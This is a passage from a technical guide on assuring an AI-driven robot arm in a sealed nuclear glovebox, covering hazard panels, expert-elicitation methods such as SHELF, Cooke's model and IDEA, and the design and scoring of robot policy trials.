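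A later RAICo-funded project at the University of York did build a test rig, with an industrial arm, two 3D cameras, a mock glass wall and 3D-printed "fuel pellets". Imrie and Stefanakos report in *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (2025) that the researchers combined an analysis of functional failures with SHARD, a version of HAZOP for software. They used the results to derive requirements for classifying and placing objects correctly, handling them safely, completing tasks reliably and keeping the glovebox intact.

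### What the 2023 regulatory sandbox concluded

In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies explore how someone might justify a new technology, without making a formal decision about it. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* describes the 2023 pilot as the world's first in nuclear regulation. One of the pilot's two cases was a robotic glovebox for highly radioactive material, for which Adelard wrote parts of a mock safety case.

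The participants didn't think the AI component's reliability could be quantified at the time, and they feared that such numbers would encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure could have serious consequences, they advised setting the AI's probability of failure to 1. Adelard's later advice to treat failures as random and give them a rate need not conflict with this, because a team can measure a rate in trials without relying on it to prevent a breach.

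Assuming failure makes the panel's work on breaches easier. Its members can assume that the arm will lower a pot into a blocked port, without arguing about how often, and ask what would keep the powder away from people. The assumption helps less with spills inside the box, where the team has to weigh the cost of cleaning up against the robot's benefits and needs some idea of how often spills will occur.

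The main engineering change the participants identified for autonomous operation was to replace the glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force a faulty arm could exert. They also discussed weaker arms and designs in which the arm can't hit the containment. After an AI failure, the system should put itself into a safe state and give the operator enough time to decide what to do. These measures work even if the panel has missed the decision that leads to a collision, so they are more dependable than a long list of forbidden movements.

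The participants also called for a separate hazard analysis for each way of using the AI, and they considered two. In the first, a person steers the arm and the AI pushes back through the controls to prevent collisions, so a false warning could push the person's hand in the wrong direction. In the second, the arm works alone under remote supervision, and the supervisor might notice a problem too late.

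These findings are not formal regulatory positions. ONR ran another sandbox in 2025–26, but its *Regulatory sandboxing* report (2026) covers weld inspection and nuclear waste sorting, and describes no further work on the glovebox robot.

### How panels miss hazards

A panel can agree on something false because all its members learned it from the same design documents. The York researchers assumed in their analysis that objects are disentangled before the arm handles them and that nobody needs to correct anything by hand. Both assumptions are reasonable for a test rig, but a real glovebox might contain tangled cables. Writing such assumptions down lets the panel ask what would happen if each one were false. Someone who loads the trays at the sealed box but had no part in the design would be a good person to ask.

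Confident or senior members can also end a discussion too early. If the chief engineer says the arm can't reach the window, a technician who once saw it come close may stay quiet. In the 2023 sandbox, a facilitator challenged and summarised views, the organisers held separate early meetings with industry and regulators, and participants could enter ideas on a shared electronic board at the same time. People who joined remotely found it harder to take part. These are the organisers' impressions, not experimental results, but asking everyone to write their own list before the discussion takes almost no effort.

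Conditions that nobody lists are the hardest to handle. Hawkins and colleagues accept that no team can list every situation in an open environment such as a city street. The sealed box is much simpler, but a pot could still stick to its socket or a glove could fall across the tray. Simula's taxonomy can serve as a checklist of conditions such as self-collision, blocked sensors, wrong settings and inexperienced users.

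Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. For the sealed box, the panel could start with a damaged seal and work backwards to every movement that could cause it, including movements missing from the decision table.

Two independent panels can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the panels find $n_A$ and $n_B$ scenarios, and $m$ of these appear on both lists, the estimated total is

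$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m}$$

If one panel finds 30 scenarios, the other finds 24, and 18 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 40. The panels have found 36 different scenarios between them, so about four are probably missing. The calculation assumes that the panels work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. In practice, both panels tend to find the obvious scenarios and miss the obscure ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so the team should treat it as a minimum.

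The search also has to continue after the meeting. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), confidence in a hazard list depends on continuous review by appropriate people, and unexpected hazards may appear in simulation or after deployment. If a pot sticks during a trial and nobody had listed that scenario, the panel should add it and look for related ones.

### Language models as panel assistants

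Sartaj and colleagues tested whether language models can help with this work. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the requirements documents of four industrial robot projects and asked them seven questions about sources of uncertainty, their effects and possible remedies. Two practitioners from each project, one senior and one junior, then rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

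Depending on the model, the practitioners agreed with 83–88% of the answers about warehouse robots and 79–86% of those about an autonomous ship. Agreement was lower for a robot that takes laptops apart (65–72%) and one that loads machines (63–76%). These are the two projects in which a robot handles objects, but each had only two raters, so the difference may just reflect who the raters were. All the practitioners found the uncertainties realistic, and some answers raised points they hadn't considered.

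The results are encouraging but don't show that a panel finds more hazards with a model's help. The study had no comparison group working without a model, and it measured whether raters agreed with the models' answers, not how many real hazards the models missed. The raters had 20 minutes for the questionnaire. They tended to disagree or stay neutral when an answer concerned a phase of engineering outside their experience, so some of the rejected answers may have been correct. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

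A fairer test would give similar panels the same description of a sealed box with a known set of hazards hidden in it. Only some panels would use a language model, and the researchers would count the hazards found, the false alarms and the hours spent. Until a team has such results for its own kind of task, it should let the panel write its list before asking a model what is missing. The experts will then think for themselves first, and they can check each of the model's suggestions against the actual box.

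## Turning expert judgement into probabilities

The team knows from the panel's list of hazardous scenarios what could go wrong at the sealed box, but not how often. Trials are the best way to find out. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that expert judgement should not replace data a team could collect, so nobody should ask specialists how often the gripper slips if a technician can spend a week testing it with dummy pots.

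Expert estimates are useful when the team can't wait for trials, such as when it has to choose the thickness of the windows before the box is built, or when a test is too dangerous to run, such as driving the arm into the port's seal with real powder inside. An estimate can also be a starting point that the team revises after failure-free trials. For breaches, the 2023 sandbox's advice to assume failure still applies, so the team shouldn't rely on an estimate as its main protection.

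### Asking a question that has an answer

The question "How likely is the arm to drop a pot?" has no single answer because it doesn't define a drop, the number of carries or the conditions. A better version, with invented details, is: "If the current policy carries 10,000 clean, full steel pots from the tray to the port with the fixed lamps on, in how many carries will the pot leave the gripper before it is inside the port?" The event is the pot leaving the gripper too early, so a pot that slips a little but stays between the fingers doesn't count. The exposure is 10,000 carries, and the conditions cover the pots, the policy and the lamps. In principle, somebody could run the carries and count the drops.

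Hanea and colleagues recommend asking about frequencies in this way when an event can repeat. They also recommend asking for percentiles instead of a single number. For example, an expert might think 40 drops is as likely to be too high as too low, with a 5% chance of fewer than 10 and a 5% chance of more than 200. The gap between 10 and 200 reflects the expert's epistemic uncertainty about the drop rate, which itself describes the aleatory variation from carry to carry.

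Even the scale used for an answer can affect an expert's estimate. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten questions with known answers, six to be answered as a percentage and four as a number of people per 100,000. One specialist's answers stood out from the others' on exactly the four questions that used the per-100,000 scale, and moved closer to theirs after the three had talked.

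A breach is too rare to judge in one step. Wilkerson and Smith (2018), in *Customised Structural Elicitation*, argue that a team should first agree how the events depend on each other, because experts usually hold those views more securely than their numbers. The panel might agree that powder escapes through a window only if the arm leaves its path, then hits the window, and the window then cracks. With invented estimates for the three steps, the probability per carry is

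$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{50} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Each estimate after the first must assume that the previous steps have happened. For example, an arm that has left its path may be moving unusually fast, so the experts should judge the window's strength against a fast arm. Errors also multiply, so if all three estimates are three times too low, the true probability is 27 times the calculated one.

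### Anchors and narrow ranges

People misjudge numbers in predictable ways. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) describes an experiment on about 180 people taking training courses. They estimated the probability that the 2011 census counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it counted more than 2 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both, an effect called anchoring. A facilitator who begins by asking whether the arm could drop 500 pots will probably get higher estimates than one who begins by asking about 5.

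Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In some studies, only 65% of the ranges that people called 95% certain contained the true value. A small experiment in the same article suggests one reason. Participants planning a drive to Heathrow Airport gave a first upper limit of about 90 minutes, whether they were asked for a time they were 95% sure of or "almost sure" of. If people treat both as simply "very likely", asking them directly for a one-in-a-million probability is pointless.

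Hanea and colleagues report that neither credentials nor peer recommendations predict how well an expert judges uncertain facts. They advise choosing experts with varied backgrounds, and say that most protocols work with four to ten people.

### SHELF: agreeing on one distribution

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a set of documents and software by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley for running a group session with experts. Williams and colleagues describe the steps. A facilitator trains the experts with a practice question, and the experts declare any interests and list their evidence. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, followed by the median and the quartiles (a quarter of the probability lies below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper one). Starting with the extremes is meant to reduce anchoring and overconfidence.

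The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers, shows the group all the curves and asks why they differ. The experts then agree on a distribution for a "rational impartial observer", an imaginary person who has heard the whole discussion but has no stake in it. They can still keep their own opinions. Finally, the facilitator states what the agreed distribution implies, such as a 10% chance of more than 150 drops, and the group adjusts it if that seems wrong.

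In an invented example, a robot engineer expects 20 drops and a technician expects 150. When they discuss their estimates, they discover that the engineer was thinking of clean pots and the technician of dusty ones, so they split the question in two. Averaging their numbers would have hidden the misunderstanding. But discussion can create false confidence, because people tend to settle on a view everyone finds acceptable.

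### Cooke's classical model: scoring the experts

The risk analyst Roger Cooke took a different approach, in which experts work separately and their influence depends on how well they answer test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, but the experts don't. For each question, test or real, they usually give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers over many questions should fall into these intervals in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

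Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas. If $N$ is the number of known questions, $s_k$ the observed share of true answers in interval $k$ and $p_k$ the expected share, then

$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln \frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

An empty interval adds nothing to $T$. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds $T$. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The table shows the calculation for two invented experts and ten questions.

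| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | Expert A: share | Expert A: $s\ln(s/p)$ | Expert B: share | Expert B: $s\ln(s/p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 5% | 20% | 0.277 | 10% | 0.069 |
| 5th percentile to median | 45% | 30% | −0.122 | 40% | −0.047 |
| Median to 95th percentile | 45% | 20% | −0.162 | 50% | 0.053 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 5% | 30% | 0.538 | 0% | 0 |
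| Sum | 100% | 100% | 0.531 | 100% | 0.075 |
| $T$ (sum × 20) | | | 10.6 | | 1.5 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.014 | | 0.68 |

Half of the true answers fell outside Expert A's 90% ranges, and only one in ten fell outside Expert B's. The scores are rough because the chi-squared formula is only approximate for so few questions. With ten questions, no expert can score above 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall into an interval.

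Calibration alone would let experts do well by giving enormous ranges. If all ten answers fell inside an expert's ranges, five on each side of the median, the score would still be 0.55. Cooke therefore added an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the span that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the fraction of this span that interval $k$ takes up, the information score is the average over the known questions of

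$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

Suppose the span runs from 0 to 100. Expert A gives 18, 20 and 22, and Expert B gives 5, 20 and 50. Their information scores are 2.60 and 0.56. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. If these information scores are typical of all ten questions, the products are about 0.036 and 0.38, which give weights of 9% and 91%. Expert A gets much less weight, despite being much more precise, because A was wrong so often.

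The analyst then applies these weights to the experts' answers to the real questions. If Expert A gives a 60% chance of more than 100 drops and Expert B gives 10%, the combined probability is about 14%, compared with 35% for a simple average. The analyst can also exclude experts below a certain calibration score. In Cooke's full method, the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution its best score on the known questions.

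### How well performance weights work

Calleo's reanalysis of 45 published studies supports testing experts, because 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. It is less clear that weighting experts by their scores gives better answers. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 studies, and performance weights did better in 44. But they judged the results by calibration times information, the same product that sets the weights, which may have favoured Cooke's method.

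For a fairer test, Williams and colleagues calculated the weights from nine of their questions, used them to predict the answer to the tenth, and repeated this for each question. They also ran a SHELF session with the same three specialists. Cooke's method had the smallest average squared error (14.7, against 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for equal weights). On two other scores, which take the whole distribution into account, SHELF did best, and Cooke's method and equal weights were almost level. The comparison slightly favours SHELF, because the specialists were answering the questions for the second time and had facilitators to help them.

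The study also shows how much experts' weights can depend on the choice of questions. Cooke's method gave no weight to the specialist who had stood out on the four questions that asked for figures per 100,000. Without those questions, that specialist would have had the largest weight, 45%. Critics have long argued that ten questions are too few. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

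Calleo also points out that the formula treats the known questions as independent, although one unexpected event can shift many answers in the same direction. In simulations of this effect, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only about 5% should have. In three real studies, sets of 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Performance weights still did well when Calleo tested them on new questions in a simulation. Without a cut-off, their error was 13–19% lower than that of equal weights. With the cut-off that Cooke's method recommends, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the results ranged from 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse. Correcting the scores for dependence made them fairer to the experts but didn't improve the predictions. The simulated experts kept the same biases from one question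 to the next, which real experts may not do. A team with six experts and ten known questions should probably leave out the cut-off and check whether equal weights would lead to a different decision. If so, the team needs more questions or some trials.

### IDEA: estimating twice in private

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines private estimates with discussion. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, the experts first study the material alone and write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator then leads a discussion focused on the largest disagreements. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

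For each question, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Choosing their own confidence level is meant to be easier than finding a range that fits a level someone else has set. The analyst then has to convert the ranges to the same confidence level, such as 90%. If an expert guesses 40 drops, with a range of 20 to 80 and 60% confidence, a simple conversion multiplies both distances from the best guess by 90/60, which gives a range of 10 to 100.

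Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to show which of the three protocols works best. IDEA seems a sensible default for the sealed box because the discussion can clear up misunderstandings about dusty pots, and a technician can still disagree with the chief engineer in private. The team could add questions with known answers to find out whose ranges are too narrow.

### Recent panels on AI risk

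Several panels have quantified AI risks since 2025, though the ones below concern cyberattacks and harm to society, not robot arms. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour pilot of IDEA. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group with a language model could create working malware, given the hardest hacking exercise the model could solve. They knew the estimated chance without a model was 25%.

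Discussion helped at first. One expert's answer to the first exercise dropped from 75% to 30%, and Murray and colleagues later excluded two people who had misread the question. But the experts worked in two separate groups, and their answers diverged. By the fourth exercise, the final answers were 55–60% in one group and 33% in the other, although both had the same information. The first group thought such a capable model would greatly help unskilled criminals, while the second thought real malware was too messy for the exercises to reveal much. If all the experts had worked in one group, they would have appeared to agree. The team with the sealed box could split its panel in two for the most important questions, because agreement between separate groups is stronger evidence than agreement within one.

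*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, used IDEA to estimate how AI changes the risk of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The correlation between how unusual an expert's estimates were and how wide a range the expert gave varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some were very confident even when their estimates were far from everyone else's.

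The same study had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Its answers varied less than the humans' did, and five roles played by one model are not really independent opinions. Nobody knows the true values, so agreement with the human experts doesn't show that the model is accurate.

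Asking more experts doesn't remove the errors they share. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, in which participants saw each other's anonymous answers and could revise their own. The panel estimated that, if organisations and governments add no new AI safeguards, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9–26.4%).

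That interval shows how precisely the survey measured the experts' average belief, not how much they disagreed. It would shrink with a larger panel even if everyone shared the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Their definition of catastrophe included a million deaths, losses of 100 billion dollars and the global collapse of democracy, so two experts who both answered 20% may have had different events in mind.

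### When past systems are a poor guide

Experts usually base their estimates on experience with earlier systems. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, point out that this is difficult even for ordinary machines, because a design's reliability also depends on later decisions about manufacture, use and maintenance. In their *Rejoinder* (2006) to comments on that paper, they add that sudden changes in how a system operates can make old records less relevant.

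A new robot policy can be such a change. A specialist who learned from older models how much lighting matters would have badly overestimated the danger of a failed lamp with newer models, and might underestimate a new weakness, such as dependence on the wrist camera.

This is a problem for Cooke's method, which assumes that experts who do well on questions with known answers will also do well on the real ones. Ten such questions about one old policy would mostly test how well the experts remember that policy. The answers would also all depend on how good the policy was. If it was better than anyone expected, all ten would fall on the same side of the experts' medians, and the method would count one surprise ten times.

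The team could instead take its questions with known answers from several policies and tasks, including the new policy. A separate group could run the new policy with dummy pots in layouts the experts haven't seen, and keep the results secret until the experts have made their predictions. Suppose the experts' 90% ranges contained nine of ten results for the old policy but only five of ten for the new one (invented figures). The team should then widen the experts' other ranges for the new policy, including those for conditions too dangerous to test, and repeat the exercise after every major retraining.

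## Designing the trials

Most of the evidence about the sealed box has to come from trials with dummy pots, and extra rollouts don't fix a badly planned trial. If technicians always put the pot back in the middle of the tray, the team learns nothing about pots at the edge, even from a thousand successes. The team therefore has to decide before the first rollout what it wants to show, how to choose layouts and score rollouts, and when to stop.

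### The claim and its conditions

A trial can estimate how well one policy performs or compare two policies to see which is better. Either way, the claim has to state its conditions. A hypothetical claim for the sealed box is: "With clean steel pots and trays loaded by the usual technicians, the current checkpoint delivers at least 95% of pots undamaged within two minutes."

Researchers who compare policies often make the task harder than normal, because two policies that almost always succeed are difficult to tell apart. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute aimed for success rates around 50% in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The resulting success rates show which policy is better but don't predict how often a robot would fail in ordinary work.

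They also chose altered conditions that were easy to set up and avoided those in which most attempts would fail, which makes sense for a ranking. The team with the sealed box needs to test the conditions that its panel linked to harm, such as powder on the wrist camera, even if the arm nearly always fails in them. It should report those results separately, because a failure rate pooled from 50 rollouts with a dirty lens and 200 ordinary ones wouldn't apply to any real working day.

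As a rule, the team should keep constant in the trials whatever it will keep constant in service, and vary whatever will vary. The bolted lamps can stay as they are, but the pots should contain different amounts of powder. If one careful technician loads every tray in the trials and five people do it in service, the trials will probably show better performance than the robot achieves in service. Some factors, such as wear on the finger pads, unavoidably change slowly. Running the models or conditions in random order stops that wear from favouring one of them.

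### Fixed, fresh and shared layouts

With a fixed set, the team uses the same layouts in every test. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a fixed set for each task that the researchers used both in a simulator and on a real robot. A fixed set is also good for checking the arm after a repair or a software update. If the arm used to succeed on 48 of 50 layouts and now succeeds on 41, the drop cannot be due to harder layouts. But these results give little evidence of how the arm will perform on layouts outside the set.

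To estimate a failure rate for the safety case, the team needs new layouts drawn at random from the mix it expects the robot to meet in service. A computer should choose them, because people may pick easy layouts, as some testers in *RoboChallenge* did.

To compare two models, the team should run both on the same layouts. Suppose a fifth of all layouts are hard. If each model gets its own 50, one may happen to face 14 hard layouts and the other only 6, and the difference in their scores will look like a difference in skill. Shared layouts prevent this because both models face the same hard ones. The team can still draw new layouts at random, as long as both models run on them.

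Any set of layouts becomes less trustworthy each time the team uses its results to make a decision. Suppose ten models all have a true success rate of 80%, and the team tests each with 50 rollouts. If their scores vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average, by luck alone.

Training on test results is a more direct form of reuse. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) improved a humanoid robot's policy in rounds. In each round, the robot made 100 attempts per task on a fixed test suite. These attempts gave the policy's success rate and then became training data for the next policy. Success came close to 100% after two rounds. This is an efficient way to improve a robot, but every policy after the first had learned from attempts at the test. The score is still informative if the robot will only ever meet the test conditions, but a safety claim about other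 layouts would need trials on new layouts.

The team should therefore keep one set of layouts for development and reserve another for the final measurement. It can narrow down the candidates without using either set. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, made the validation loss more useful by counting only the moments that decide the outcome, such as the grasp. Across 27 simulated checkpoints, the rank correlation between this loss and the success rate was −0.87, compared with −0.61 when they counted every moment. A perfect measure would score −1, since lower loss should go with higher success. This loss could help a team choose which two of ten checkpoints to test in trials, though Huang and colleagues don't offer it as a substitute for rollouts.

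### Toyota's blind comparison

Barreiros and colleagues tested whether a policy benefits from learning many tasks before it specialises in one. They pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, trained copies of it further on single tasks, and compared each copy with a policy trained only on that task. They ran 50 real rollouts of each policy per task and condition, and 200 in simulation. The study used 1,800 real rollouts and over 47,000 simulated ones in total.

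The real rollouts were grouped into bundles, each consisting of one layout and one rollout by each policy, in random order. The operator didn't know which policy was running. This blinding matters because operators set up the scene, decide when to give up and judge the result, and their hopes for one policy could affect any of these steps. The random order spreads changes in the room, such as fading daylight, across all the policies.

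Before each rollout, the operator matched the scene to an image laid over the live camera picture, as in *RoboChallenge*. This worked well for objects close to the table, but tall objects became badly distorted when the researchers adapted images to different robot stations. Operators sometimes misplaced an object, used a similar but wrong one, or left one out. Scenes with fine particles or irreversible actions, such as cutting, were among the hardest to reset. A team with one box and one fixed camera can avoid the distortion, but it can't restore a film of powder on a pot by matching a picture, so it needs a set of dummy pots prepared in advance.

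The researchers tested the specialists and the single-task policies in simulation on 16 tasks from the pretraining. The specialists were clearly better on 3 tasks under ordinary conditions and on 10 with altered lighting, textures and cameras. Both kinds of policy did worse on most tasks when conditions changed, but the gap between them widened. On the real robots, the specialists were clearly better on 2 of 3 tasks under ordinary conditions and in 2 of 5 combinations of task and altered condition. A team that had run only the ordinary simulated trials would have seen much less reason to prefer the specialists.

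The specialists didn't always outperform the single-task policies. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the specialist succeeded in 33.5% of rollouts and the single-task policy in 68.5%. In 89 of the specialist's 200 rollouts, the robot never left its starting pose before time ran out. Many demonstrations began with the robot hardly moving, because of operator error or slow software, and the model had probably learned to wait. When the researchers removed these moments from the pretraining data, robots started sooner, but the pretrained model more often carried out the wrong task. Oddly, the specialist didn't freeze under altered conditions.

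The study's main limitation is that it doesn't account for randomness in training. If $w$ stands for the numbers inside a trained network, the success rate that a set of data leads to is an average over all the networks that training might produce:

$$p(\text{success} \mid \text{data}) = \int p(\text{success} \mid w)\; p(w \mid \text{data})\; dw$$

Barreiros and colleagues state that their uncertainty estimates cover only the first factor, the success of a given network. If they retrained everything with new seeds, some single-task comparisons might change. They did not do this because of the cost, which few laboratories could afford. The sealed-box team's problem is easier because it needs evidence only about the one checkpoint it will install.

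The public dataset from the study (2026) lists the outcome of each rollout, so other researchers can check the comparisons. But its files have no column for the layout, a gap similar to the one in *ArmnetBench*.

### Scoring a rollout

Operators in the Toyota study answered yes-or-no questions about each real rollout, such as whether the robot grasped the apple or dropped it. Long tasks also received a score for the share of steps completed, so that a robot that nearly finished ranked above one that did nothing. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases and with the answers to individual questions in 6.25%.

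These error rates are low for a study of policies that succeed about half the time. But if an arm fails in only 1% of rollouts, the same error rates could produce more wrong verdicts than there are real failures. The sealed-box team should therefore rely on measurements where it can, such as each pot's weight before and after, and have a second person check the video of every rollout that supports its main claim.

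The time limit on a trial can affect the measured success rate as much as the policy does. In simulation, each rollout ended at a fixed time. On the real robots, operators stopped a rollout only if the robot had succeeded, behaved dangerously, or made no progress for a while. The specialist policy for turning a mug upright succeeded in 88% of real rollouts and 46.5% of simulated ones. When the researchers applied the simulator's time limit to the real recordings, the 88% fell to 50%, so the limit accounted for most of the gap. It accounted for little of the gap in a task with a kiwi fruit, where the success rate was 82% on the real robot, 70% with the simulator's limit applied, and 9% in simulation.

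If an operator stops a rollout as dangerous when the arm is 20 mm from a window, nobody knows whether it would have hit the glass. The team should write down in advance that such a rollout counts as unsafe, and should log the reason for every stop. Otherwise the results will list an arm that swings at the window and an arm that never moves simply as failures.

### Tasks completed unsafely

A rollout can succeed at its task and still be unsafe. For *SAFESTAGE*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 97 simulated tasks to measure how often this happens. Each task had at least one safe solution and at least one unsafe solution that was more direct. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is standing on the can. If the robot simply moves the can, it completes the task but the bottle falls.

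Four policies attempted each task 30 times, ten times in each of three fixed scenes. One program checked whether the robot had reached the goal, and another assessed safety using contacts, movements and positions in the simulator. After the robot reached the goal, the simulation ran for another five seconds to catch objects that rolled away or fell over late. On 240 recorded rollouts, the safety program flagged 98.8% of those that human reviewers judged unsafe, and the reviewers agreed with 95.8% of its flags. The table gives the results for ordinary instructions, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

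| Where the danger lay | Tasks | Success | Safe success | Share of successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the starting layout, such as a bottle on the can | 27 | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% |
| On the way, such as a stack of cans in the path | 40 | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% |
| In the final state, such as an orange rolling off a plate | 30 | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% |
| All tasks | 97 | 33.7% | 9.8% | 71% |

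A general reminder to work safely raised the rate of safe success only from 9.8% to 10.1%. Describing the particular danger in the instruction lowered it to 5.9%, mainly because the policies completed fewer tasks.

A low violation rate can also mislead. The policy GR00T N1.7 had the fewest violations in the final state but also the lowest success rate, and Luo and colleagues suggest that it may rarely have got far enough to leave anything in a dangerous position. The team running the trials therefore needs to count four outcomes separately: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure.

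The 71% comes from tasks designed to tempt a robot into unsafe shortcuts, so it should not be generalised to other tasks. *SAFEVLA-BENCH* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of ordinary tasks because it added safety scores to existing simulated benchmarks without changing the tasks. Its rules included bans on contact forces above 200 newtons, pushing bystander objects by more than 5 mm and tilting held objects by more than 15°. On the LIBERO tabletop tasks, 15 policies each succeeded in over 90% of rollouts but broke a rule in 18–28% of them. On a set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. The policy with the highest success rate there, 81.9%, ranked sixth of nine for safety.

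These figures depend on the thresholds, and simulators calculate contact forces imprecisely. In a small pilot on a real arm, Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successes were unsafe. That is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it shows that the problem exists outside simulation.

In the LIBERO tasks, forces above the limit typically lasted a single control step, so an operator watching the arm, or a slow sensor, could easily miss them. In one kitchen task, every policy broke a rule each time it succeeded, which may mean that the task requires contact or that the rule is too strict. The sealed-box team can check for either problem by scoring its human demonstrations first. If skilled people break a rule in half of their placements, the team should change the rule or the port before it tests the arm.

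### When to stop testing

Checking results as they come in and stopping once one model is clearly ahead makes a false winner more likely if the team uses an ordinary statistical test. Suppose two models are equally good, and the team tests for a difference at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant difference. The chance of declaring a winner is then about 14% instead of 5%. Adding rollouts after a disappointing result and testing again causes the same problem.

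A simple remedy is to divide the permitted error in advance. If the team plans three looks at the data and allows each a false-alarm rate of one third of 5%, the overall false-alarm rate cannot exceed 5%. This method is valid, but it requires stronger evidence than necessary at each look.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for comparing two models on pass-or-fail results that needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods of the same kind. The testers first set the maximum number of trials and the acceptable risk of declaring a false winner. A program then works out, for every possible count of successes, whether to declare a winner or continue, so that the total risk stays within that limit. The trial ends early if the difference is obvious, and the method declares no winner if the evidence is still weak at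 the maximum. The method assumes that the layouts are independent random draws, so an operator mustn't start choosing easier ones halfway through.

A comparison that stops early tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, because it stops when that model has been doing well. The success rate for the safety case should therefore come from a separate trial with a number of rollouts fixed in advance. The team can still halt that trial to prevent damage, but it must keep the result that made it stop, because repairing the arm and restarting the count from zero would leave the most important rollout out of the record.

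### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

Simulated rollouts are cheap, but their success rate may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real rollouts to correct a large number of simulated ones. The team draws $n+N$ layouts at random and runs them all in simulation. It then picks $n$ of them at random and runs those on the real robot as well. If $f_i$ is the simulated score for layout $i$ and $Y_i$ the real one, the estimate is

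$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i)$$

where the second sum covers the layouts with both scores. The first term is the average simulated score, and the second corrects it by the average error of the simulator. In an invented example, the arm succeeds on 82% of 1,000 simulated layouts. On the 60 layouts with real rollouts, it succeeds on 85% in simulation and 75% in reality, so the simulator is 10 points too optimistic and the corrected estimate is 72%. This is below the real result of 75% because the simulation shows that those 60 layouts were slightly easier than average.

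The real layouts need to be chosen at random, because if technicians ran only the interesting ones on the real arm, the correction would apply only to those. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same approach for fine manipulation, also chooses the real layouts at random.

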